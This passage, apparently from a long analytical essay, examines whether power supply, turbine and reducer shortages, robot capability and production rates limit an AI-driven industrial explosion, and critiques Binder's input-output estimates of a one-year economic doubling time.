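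Small projects attract protests too. In November 2026, people demonstrated in Amsterdam against a planned data center that Microsoft has leased. It would have three 85-meter buildings and 78 megawatts of power, less than 1% of the Portsmouth plant's capacity. Electricity bills may add to the opposition. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that higher demand from data centers raises the cost of running the US grid.

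When a town refuses a data center, the developer usually builds it somewhere else, since developers can choose among many sites. Opposition could slow AI much more if whole states or countries also refused data centers.

In the fall of 2026, investors worried about how companies would finance so much construction. Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) reports Wood Mackenzie's forecast that US spending on generating equipment for data centers could rise from $2.6 billion in 2025 to $65 billion by 2030, growth of about 90% a year. A gas plant also has to earn money for decades, long after its first customer's chips are obsolete.

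McKinsey considers overbuilding unlikely, partly because 39% of companies in a 2025 survey reported that AI had a measurable effect on their earnings. The survey result is evidence of demand for AI, but it doesn't show that builders can borrow enough to meet it.

Turbine contracts are an early, ambiguous sign of how buyers reacted. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova signed contracts for 52 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026. About 41 of those came in the first half, leaving only about 11 for the third quarter, roughly half the earlier quarterly pace. Buyers may have become more cautious, or they may have been unwilling to pay higher prices for delivery in the 2030s. GE Vernova itself has become more optimistic and now expects at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year.

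### Has power slowed AI so far?

Difficulty getting power has delayed individual data centers, sometimes by years, and has clearly raised costs. It has also influenced where companies build, mostly within the United States. There is much less evidence that it has slowed AI as a whole. Sales of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the shortage of chips could explain why they haven't grown faster.

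The next few years look harder. Epoch AI found that chips used for training did about 1.28 times as much computing per watt each year from 2010 to 2024. If that continues while computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, AI's demand for electricity will almost double annually:

$$\frac{2.5}{1.28} \approx 1.95$$

AI data centers in North America had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023. If that capacity grew by a factor of 1.95 a year, it would reach about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 320 gigawatts at the end of 2030, which is two-thirds of the average power that the United States generated in 2023. The increase in 2030 alone would be more than twice the generating capacity that all the world's turbine factories can now produce in a year.

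Forecasters expect far less. Wood Mackenzie thinks US data center capacity of all kinds may reach 110 gigawatts by 2030. If ordinary computing takes 60 gigawatts, as Epoch AI assumed, AI would have 50. AI's power supply could then grow only about 22% a year from the end of 2026, and its computing power about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. That is a little slower than the 1.7-fold growth that chip factories might still allow after AI has taken every advanced wafer, and the slowdown would begin several years earlier. Power would then be the tighter limit after all, as in Epoch AI's ranking.

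The calculation depends heavily on the 110 gigawatts, though, and Wood Mackenzie's 2019 forecast for solar panels turned out to be far too low.

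## Building robots by the million

Chip factories and power plants need people to build and run them. AI that could do all office work would still depend on human electricians, welders and machine operators until robots could do their jobs. Robots may not yet be good enough at that work, and even if they were, factories might take years to make enough of them.

### What robots could do in late 2026

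Humanoid robots have begun to do real factory tasks. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released what *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls its most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into movement. A humanoid named Apollo 2 used the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets out of bins and sort them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), though Google hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot's maker, Apptronik, said performance improved a lot after a few weeks of extra training and dropped only slightly on the real line.

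A 96% success rate is useful if someone is there to fix the mistakes. If no one fixed them, a robot that got each step right 96% of the time would correctly assemble only 44% of products that took 20 steps.

Soft objects are harder for robots to handle than brackets. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, reports that the previous version of the model could control a humanoid's whole body but tied a trash bag only 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag only 40% of the time. Google says the November version raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task. Even if both rates doubled, the robot would still fail to tie the trash bag 12% of the time and to seal the ziplock bag 20% of the time.

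General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models operated a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

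Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 rival have doubled about every five weeks since September, compared with every five months over the longer run. But in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, enough to pay an American manual worker on $40,000 a year for almost six hours. If the recent pace lasts another year, Playground expects the model to finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower long-run pace, it would finish about a quarter. Three months of data is too little to say which is more likely.

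Robot forecasts also have a bad record. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects these and many similar predictions. It also reports that language models controlling simulated robots often misunderstood their surroundings. In one scenario, a small Claude model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real-world failure rates would be lower, but a robot that works near people has to be far more reliable than the models were in these tests.

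### How many robots companies make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates world output of five kinds of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
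| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that extrapolation, because it starts from so few robots and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Customers would have little use for millions of today's models. Production would become the main limit only if robots became much more capable, and most forecasts of an industrial explosion start with robots that capable.

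### AI directing human workers

*The Industrial Explosion* divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do. In the second, robots replace them, and automated factories build more robots and factories. In the third, very small machines assemble products, perhaps copying themselves in days or weeks.

AI could direct people before capable robots exist. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and give advice, while other AI systems reorganized whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold:

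$$2\ \text{(better workers)} \times 3\ \text{(better-run firms)} \times 2\ \text{(more manual workers)} = 12 \approx 10$$

The first factor comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. The second is the gap between top firms and average firms. The third assumes that office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work.

A tenfold gain seems too high. Top firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. More output also needs more materials and equipment. Giving workers better instructions wouldn't let a turbine factory that already runs day and night make ten times as many turbines. The gain would also happen only once, since better-directed workers don't produce more workers.

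### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

Growth could continue in the second stage because robots would make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labor.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The published note prints both figures as billions.) If all that output went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years:

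$$\frac{\$5.4\ \text{trillion}}{\$2.6\ \text{trillion per year}} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}$$

This ignores the time it takes to build a complex factory, often more than a year. Davidson and Hadshar think correcting for that makes little difference, because very ambitious projects have taken less than a year. It also ignores human labor, which is roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect that running factories nonstop would more than make up for that. They then suppose that superhuman AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which reduces the doubling time to between 6 and 12 months.

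The labor correction is doubtful for equipment that is scarce now, because many of the factories that produce it already run around the clock. The calculation also treats all of manufacturing as able to produce machines, including industries such as baking that can't. It leaves out the mines, power plants and railroads that supply manufacturers, which Binder's model of the whole economy includes.

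The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for another robot in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why that is too fast. The $100,000 covers only a small share of the robot factory's cost, because companies spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, each generation of robots has to pay for a new factory in one year instead of ten, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. For a doubling time of $T$ years, with factories making up a share $f$ of the robot's present cost, the robot breaks even when:

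$$240{,}000\,T = 100{,}000\left[(1-f) + f\,\frac{10}{T}\right]$$

The doubling time is 1.1 years if factories account for a fifth of the cost, and two years if they account for all of it.

Building faster also costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, but doubling every five months would require finishing new ones in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect very large extra costs at that speed and almost none if doubling takes two years. Together, the two corrections give them a doubling time of one to two years.

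They then argue that the doubling time would fall by a further half, to a year or less, if half of a robot's cost is human intellectual work that AI could do almost for free. That overstates the effect, because faster doubling raises factory costs again. Halving the $100,000 in the equation gives 0.7 to 1.4 years, so about a year is still a reasonable reading of their numbers, but "or less" has weaker support.

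Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. Both methods give estimates of about one year or less, but in the last sentence of that analysis they expect "a few years, rather than months or decades". They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

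Later doublings could come faster as robots became cheaper to make. Using learning curves from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. The total time adds up to only six years, however many doublings there are:

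$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 6\ \text{years}$$

Something else has to stop the process before then. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10¹⁴ humanoids. They also use animals as a guide to the fastest possible doubling time. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, and fruit fly populations in days. These examples show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that a machine able to make everything in a modern economy could.

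### A shortage of precision gears

Denain and Rivière counted parts to estimate how many humanoid robots the world could make each year if every factory that now supplies a part sold its whole output to humanoid makers.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint position | 1.25 million |
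| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

A reducer is a set of precise gears between a motor and a joint. It turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers of various types. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. If each robot uses six of these, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids, 30 times as many as companies made in 2025. Robots with nimble hands would need many more reducers. Tesla's humanoid, for example, has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. Cameras and batteries, by contrast, are plentiful.

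Reducers should be much easier to scale up than leading-edge chips, because makers work to tolerances of micrometers and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already expanding aggressively. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, creating almost unlimited demand. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, they think, companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If suppliers expanded reducer output 10- to 30-fold, there would be enough reducers for 5 to 15 million, though output above 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

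Space and workers look like smaller problems. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, around 40,000 people to build it and 40,000 to 120,000 to run it. Location matters more, since a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* adds that many important humanoid parts are similar to those in electric cars, which gives China an advantage. On the Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

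For more established robots, Denain and Rivière estimate that a similar surge in demand would shorten doubling times to between 10 and 16 months. They looked at wars, in which yearly growth factors typically rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of wheeled robots now grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.71, a doubling time of a little over 15 months.

That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's one year, although Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume ordinary human engineers run everything. But the two results measure different things. Robot makers are a tiny part of industry, so they can grow quickly by buying steel, electricity and machine tools from everyone else, much as AI companies grew by taking wafers from phone makers. In an industrial explosion, the suppliers would have to double too.

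### Turning car factories over to robots

Some forecasters expect a much faster build-out because the world already has large car factories. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) estimates that converting them could raise output to a billion humanoids a year within five years, at less than $10,000 each. Todd reasons that a 1.5-tonne car weighs as much as 20 robots of 75 kilograms, so factories that make 50 million cars could in principle handle the material for a billion robots. He acknowledges that reaching that output could take much longer.

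A robot's weight is a poor guide to the parts it needs. A billion humanoids would require 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. To supply them within five years, manufacturers would have to double output every five and a half months.

*AI 2027* uses a Second World War precedent to support a fast build-out, and supposes that superintelligent AI could match Ford's three-year Willow Run bomber project in one year. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work. Expertise in those fields does not necessarily help in judging how long it takes to retool a car plant.

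Willow Run was a new plant, so Ford reused its managers and mass-production experience more than its buildings. Other carmakers did convert existing factories, mostly to make military vehicles, which resemble cars. Modern conversions can be quick. Ford switched a large plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Converting an assembly plant within a year therefore seems realistic even without superintelligence. Getting enough parts to keep the plant running is harder.

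Wartime growth rates offer another test of Todd's forecast. The table starts with the 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 and applies the growth that Denain and Rivière found in four wartime industries.

| Wartime industry | Yearly growth factor before | During the war | Humanoids a year after five years at the wartime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 400,000 |
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.8 million |
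| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 29 million |
| US synthetic rubber | About 1 | 4.65 | 35 million |

None of these figures comes close to a billion. In the forum discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, made a "wild guess" that humanoid output could grow about tenfold a year in a comparable effort. Five years at that rate would give 1.6 billion. But he read the aircraft record as showing that output rose tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. Applied to humanoids, that pattern gives 1.3 to 2.6 million after five years, much like the figure for fighter planes.

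Robot production might still grow faster than the wartime precedent suggests. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth more than any wartime product, and AI could plan the conversion better than people did. Purpose-built factories also aren't always necessary, since small workshops in Ukraine began the expansion that raised attack drone production to more than 2 million a year. However, wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and nobody yet has a working general-purpose humanoid robot to copy.

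### Objections from the factory floor

People who have worked in factories tend to doubt that better AI would remove the delays. A commenter on Todd's estimate objected that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck, and that getting materials to the right place at the right time usually is. In another online discussion, someone with long experience of industrial sites argued that researchers dismiss problems that look basic. Folding sheet metal, for example, is a routine job but extremely difficult for machine learning, and many simple tasks need a specialist. Even a factory able to build others like it would take years to get going because of permits and raw materials. The commenter expected a major robotics company founded now to mature around 2040, noting that SpaceX, founded in 2002, was only just about to sell shares to the public. (That comparison is weak. A company can build rockets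 for years without listing on a stock exchange.)

One of the scenario's authors had answered a similar doubt by arguing that if AI companies are close to automating AI research, they are probably also close to robots that can build and run power plants and mines. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* records a similar disagreement about AI that could maintain its own factories, mines and robots without human help. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

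Recent results favor the optimists on control. Playground's rankings showed no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but then the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months, mostly because of new language models. Sheet-metal folding may be the same kind of problem. The objection is stronger for a whole production line. AI could train robots for 200 different jobs at once and have them all ready in a few weeks. But a badly made part may not cause trouble until ten stations later, and engineers can't find that out until the earlier stations are running and the materials have arrived.

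## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Robot makers can't keep doubling their output for long unless the mines, mills and factories that supply them double too. In a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the whole system could grow. The series is the most detailed attempt so far to include physical production in a forecast of AI takeoff. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double in about a year, close to the estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*. Today's economy would need several years to reach that growth rate, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines.

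### A two-industry economy

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017. Companion tables give the value of the equipment and buildings that each industry holds, and how fast those assets wear out.

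A small invented economy shows how to get a growth rate from such tables. It has two industries, machinery and electricity, and robots do all the work for free. Making $1 of machinery a year uses up $0.10 of machinery parts and $0.25 of electricity, and requires $0.80 of equipment. Generating $1 of electricity a year requires $4 of equipment and no other inputs. A tenth of all equipment wears out each year.

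Suppose the economy makes $100 billion of machinery a year. That takes $25 billion of electricity, so the two industries together need equipment worth:

$$0.80 \times 100 + 4 \times 25 = \$180\ \text{billion}$$

Of the $100 billion of new machinery, $10 billion goes into parts and $18 billion replaces worn-out equipment. If nobody consumes anything, the other $72 billion adds to the stock:

$$\frac{72}{180} = 0.40\ \text{per year}$$

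An economy's maximum growth rate is the fastest rate at which it can expand if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. It compounds continuously, so a rate of 0.40 a year means 49% growth over twelve months and a doubling time of $\ln 2 / 0.40$, or 1.7 years.

The mix of industries matters as much as the amount of equipment. Suppose power plants made up $160 billion of the $180 billion, leaving only $20 billion for machinery factories. Those factories could make $25 billion of machinery a year. Parts would take $2.5 billion and replacements $18 billion, leaving $4.5 billion for growth, or 2.5% a year. The owners could do better by letting surplus power plants wear out and putting all the new equipment into machinery factories, which would more than double within a year.

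Binder does the same calculation for hundreds of industries using matrices. Let $x$ be the list of every industry's annual output. The matrix $A$ gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, $D$ gives the equipment it wears out, and $B$ gives the equipment it holds. With no consumption, all output goes to one of three uses:

$$x = Ax + Dx + B\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

If every industry grows at the same rate $g$, then $dx/dt = gx$, and rearranging gives:

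$$(I - A - D)^{-1}B\,x = \frac{1}{g}\,x$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix on the left converts each industry's output into the total production, including suppliers' production, needed to build the equipment behind it. Balanced growth requires a mix of industries that this matrix scales without changing its proportions, called an eigenvector. By a standard theorem for tables like these, only one such mix has positive output in every industry, and it has the largest scaling factor. The maximum growth rate is one divided by that factor. In the two-industry example, the factor is 2.5, which again gives 0.40.

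### A doubling in about a year

Binder applied this method to 398 American industries. The equipment and buildings they use, including public roads, water systems and power utilities, were worth about $34 trillion. With free labor and today's working hours, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year. Most factories stand idle for part of the week, so running them around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance, raises the maximum to 0.85.

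Labor would not be free, because someone has to build the robots and chips that replace workers. Binder adds two industries to supply them, assuming a robot body costs $30,000 and its "brain" runs in a data center. Working day and night at an American wage of $30 an hour, the robot would pay for itself in about six weeks. The table shows how this and other adjustments affect growth when factories run around the clock.

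| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and chips at Binder's central cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and chips at ten times that cost | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Central cost, and mining that needs twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| The same, plus construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, plus consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

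In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output. The result also holds outside the United States. With free labor and present working hours, a coarser version of the calculation gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, among the 16 countries with usable data.

In Binder's results, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, more than delays or poorer ores do, though Binder writes that it would not affect growth significantly. The doubling time rises by a little under a month for each multiple of the central cost. If that trend continued, a hundredfold increase would lengthen the doubling time to almost eight years. Robot bodies are unlikely to be that expensive, but the amount of computing power needed is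 much less certain. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power that would match a human brain, and the plausible range around that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

Consumption slows growth even more. Growth theory has a standard formula for how fast an economy grows if people balance consumption now against consumption later:

$$g = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\eta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the maximum growth rate, $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, and $\eta$ is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. Economists in one survey gave an average of 1.35 for $\eta$. If $\rho$ is close to zero, that reduces a maximum rate of 0.59 to about 0.44. With $\eta = 2$, the economy reinvests half its output and grows at about 0.30, doubling every 28 months. (Binder's article gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half, which seems to leave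 out construction delays.)

Binder expects competition to keep investment high. If two countries start with the same output and both could grow at 0.80 a year, one that reinvests everything will produce twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half. But Binder's expectation is a prediction about politics, so it can't be tested with input-output tables.

### Construction delays

A delay matters more in a fast-growing economy. Equipment that enters service today left its factory some time ago, when the economy was smaller, so making it took a larger share of output. If all equipment waits $\tau$ years before it becomes useful, and the economy would otherwise grow at $g_0$, the growth rate solves:

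$$g\,e^{g\tau} = g_0$$

In the two-industry economy, a one-year delay reduces growth from 0.40 to 0.30. A half-year delay reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.59, close to the 0.58 that Binder gets from the full model.

Binder's main estimate assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most large factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Even with a two-year delay for buildings and none for equipment, the growth rate would be 0.49 per year, a doubling time of 17 months.

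These delays include the time needed to make and install something, but not the time a buyer waits in line. Binder estimates that a power transformer takes about three months to make, although customers wait far longer for one. Leaving out the wait is reasonable once an economy is growing in balance, because suppliers expand in step with demand. It is less helpful at the start, because a queue like the one for gas turbines would still exist when AGI arrived.

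### Ores and fuels

Metals would run short more slowly than the growth rates might suggest. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about another 800 million tonnes. The poorest ore in use would then contain about 0.37% copper instead of 0.5%, and mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do today. If the economy grew to ten times its current size, the poorest ore would contain about 0.15% copper, and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. By then, manufacturers would probably have switched most wiring to aluminum, which is far more abundant. Binder estimates that declining ores of all metals would reduce growth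 by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

Oil is a bigger problem. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and has roughly 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. Building a second economy's worth of capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and reaching five times today's size would take more oil than exists. If the economy doubled every year, oil would run short within about two years. Natural gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

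The 0.79 figure thus applies to an economy that would soon have to change its energy supply. Using projected costs for 2030, Binder finds that an economy running entirely on nuclear power could grow at 0.50 a year, and one running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage at 0.45. A commenter objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More storage would slow growth further, since adding the four-hour batteries reduces the solar figure from 0.68 to 0.45. But stationary battery packs became 45% cheaper in 2025, so the projected costs may be too high.

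With Binder's construction delays, the solar economy would grow at about 0.40 a year. If it also reinvested only half its output, it would double every 3.3 years, or about 24% growth a year. That is eight times the normal rate of economic growth, but below the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu require for explosive growth. The headline figure of a yearly doubling therefore depends heavily on fossil fuels and on reinvesting nearly all output.

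Later in the series, Binder looks for the industry that limits growth most. Removing offices, drivers' cabs and other things that only human workers need raises the maximum rate to 1.15 a year with today's energy supply, but to only 0.48 if the economy runs on solar electricity. A solar power sector takes about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as building it consumed, directly and through suppliers, which by itself limits growth to 0.64 a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the maximum rate with free energy at about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then hold growth back.

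### The first doubling takes longer

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder first models the transition with a simple calculation. Investors divert a fraction $f$ of the existing economy's output $Y$ into a fully automated sector each year. That sector also reinvests everything it makes, so its capital $K$ grows according to:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + fY, \qquad K(t) = \frac{fY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

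Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. If each dollar of annual output requires $k$ dollars of capital, this happens after:

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gk}{f}\right)$$

About 13% of US output now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats that as the most investors could divert. With $g = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, close to Binder's "about five."

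That is probably too slow, because Binder takes $k$ from the present economy. A sector that reinvests everything and grows at 0.6 a year must produce $0.60 of net output for each dollar of capital, so its $k$ is $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. With $k = 1/g$, the formula becomes $T = \ln(1 + 1/f)/g$, and the first doubling takes 3.6 years.

| Share of output diverted | First doubling if $g = 0.6$ | First doubling if $g = 0.3$ |
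|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 1% | 7.7 years | 15.4 years |
| 0.1% | 11.5 years | 23.0 years |

Cutting the investment by more than 99% roughly triples the wait, while halving the growth rate doubles it. Even a small group of investors could therefore eventually start an industrial explosion, if the automated sector really could make everything it needed.

Binder's more detailed model drops the simple model's assumption that investors can buy exactly the machines they want. It covers 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it has. A computer searches for the investment plan that reaches the fastest-growing mix of industries soonest without reducing anyone's present consumption. Machinery and metal production double within months, because growth requires much more machinery and metal than the United States now makes. Power supply grows the slowest of the important industries,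 because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Binder uses it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Scenario, without construction delays | Power supply doubles | Reaches four times | Reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, present hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Central labor cost, present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Central labor cost, around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

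Delays and consumption lengthen the doubling time in the last row. If new equipment takes half a year to become useful and people save half of total output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% saving, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range.

Allowing the planner to scrap existing buildings and machines for parts saves a few months at most, because people still need most of them and much of the rest is housing. The result depends more on the assumption that everyone invests in the right things from the first day. Real investors would hesitate, as chipmakers and turbine manufacturers did when AI demand first rose. But they might have a head start, because companies are already expanding those industries and would probably have expanded them much further by the time AGI arrived.

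### If some tasks still need people

Binder's calculation starts after the hardest research is done. Binder, posting as djbinder, says it assumes researchers have already developed AI and robotic workers that need an amount of computation comparable to a human brain's. Vasco Grilo shared an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) and commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood." The criticism is fair, and Binder partly agrees with it. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right" but is a claim about technology.

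Binder argues that if AI could automate all but a few tasks, the gap would matter less than people think, because workers whose jobs disappear could take over the tasks that remain. If one task in 20 still needs a person, the present workforce could support 20 times today's output before labor runs short. That is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

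The arithmetic is right, and even conservative. It matches Erdil and Besiroglu's bottleneck formula with an elasticity of substitution of zero, which means nothing can make up for the missing tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output could grow 400-fold.

But the argument assumes that workers are interchangeable. If only a tenth of the workforce could learn the remaining tasks, output could only double before those workers ran short. Many workers would also have to change industries. Machinery's share of output has to rise about 16-fold, so an economy 20 times as large would need about 16 times as many people in machinery as today, even with 95% of the work automated. Retraining shop assistants as machine fitters seems feasible within a few years, especially with AI to guide them. If AI turned out to be unable to diagnose faults in precision optical systems, it would be harder to find 16 times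 as many people who can.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is less optimistic about partial automation. Its preliminary study of American growth finds that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links", the tasks where progress stays slow, would restrain a growth explosion. This is compatible with the 20-fold figure, which describes how far output can rise before the weak links limit it. The disagreement is over whether AI would take over the remaining tasks before output reached that point. Binder expects fast progress but gives no evidence that AI would do so in time.

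Binder argues that slow adoption would only postpone the explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also argues that if some places regulated production, it would move to whichever state or country allowed it, and the others would fall behind. The second argument works for goods that many countries can make, but it is weaker for something like an EUV machine, which has a single maker whose home government could restrict exports.

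### A scarce machine inside a broad industry

Even 398 industries are too few to give every important machine its own entry. In the exchange about chips, Binder acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector. The problem is worse for equipment than for purchases, because the government reports equipment for only about 70 industries. Binder gives each detailed industry the average for its group, so a chip factory gets the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as a plant that assembles computers, although chip factories are far more expensive to equip.

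So far, the estimated growth rate has been higher when the economy is divided into more industries. With free labor and present hours, the American figure is 0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. Binder attributes this to broad categories averaging fast-growing industries together with slow ones. The increase is only weak evidence against hidden bottlenecks, because the finest tables add detail about what companies buy but not about how much equipment they hold.

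A small industry could still have a large effect if its products took long enough to make. Suppose 1% of all equipment, by value, took five years to become useful and the rest took no time. Starting from 0.79, the growth rate would solve:

$$g\left(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{5g}\right) = 0.79$$

The continuous growth rate is then 0.64 per year, so the doubling time rises from 11 months to 13. With a ten-year delay it would be 19 months. This supports Binder's reply that an economy can compensate for long lead times by enlarging its supplier industries. At a growth rate of 0.64, it would have to start making about 25 times as much of the slow equipment as it was installing at the time, which is feasible because that equipment is only 1% of the total. But the reply applies only to an economy that placed its orders five years earlier. During the transition nobody has done so, and the economy can't compensate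 for the delay in the same way.

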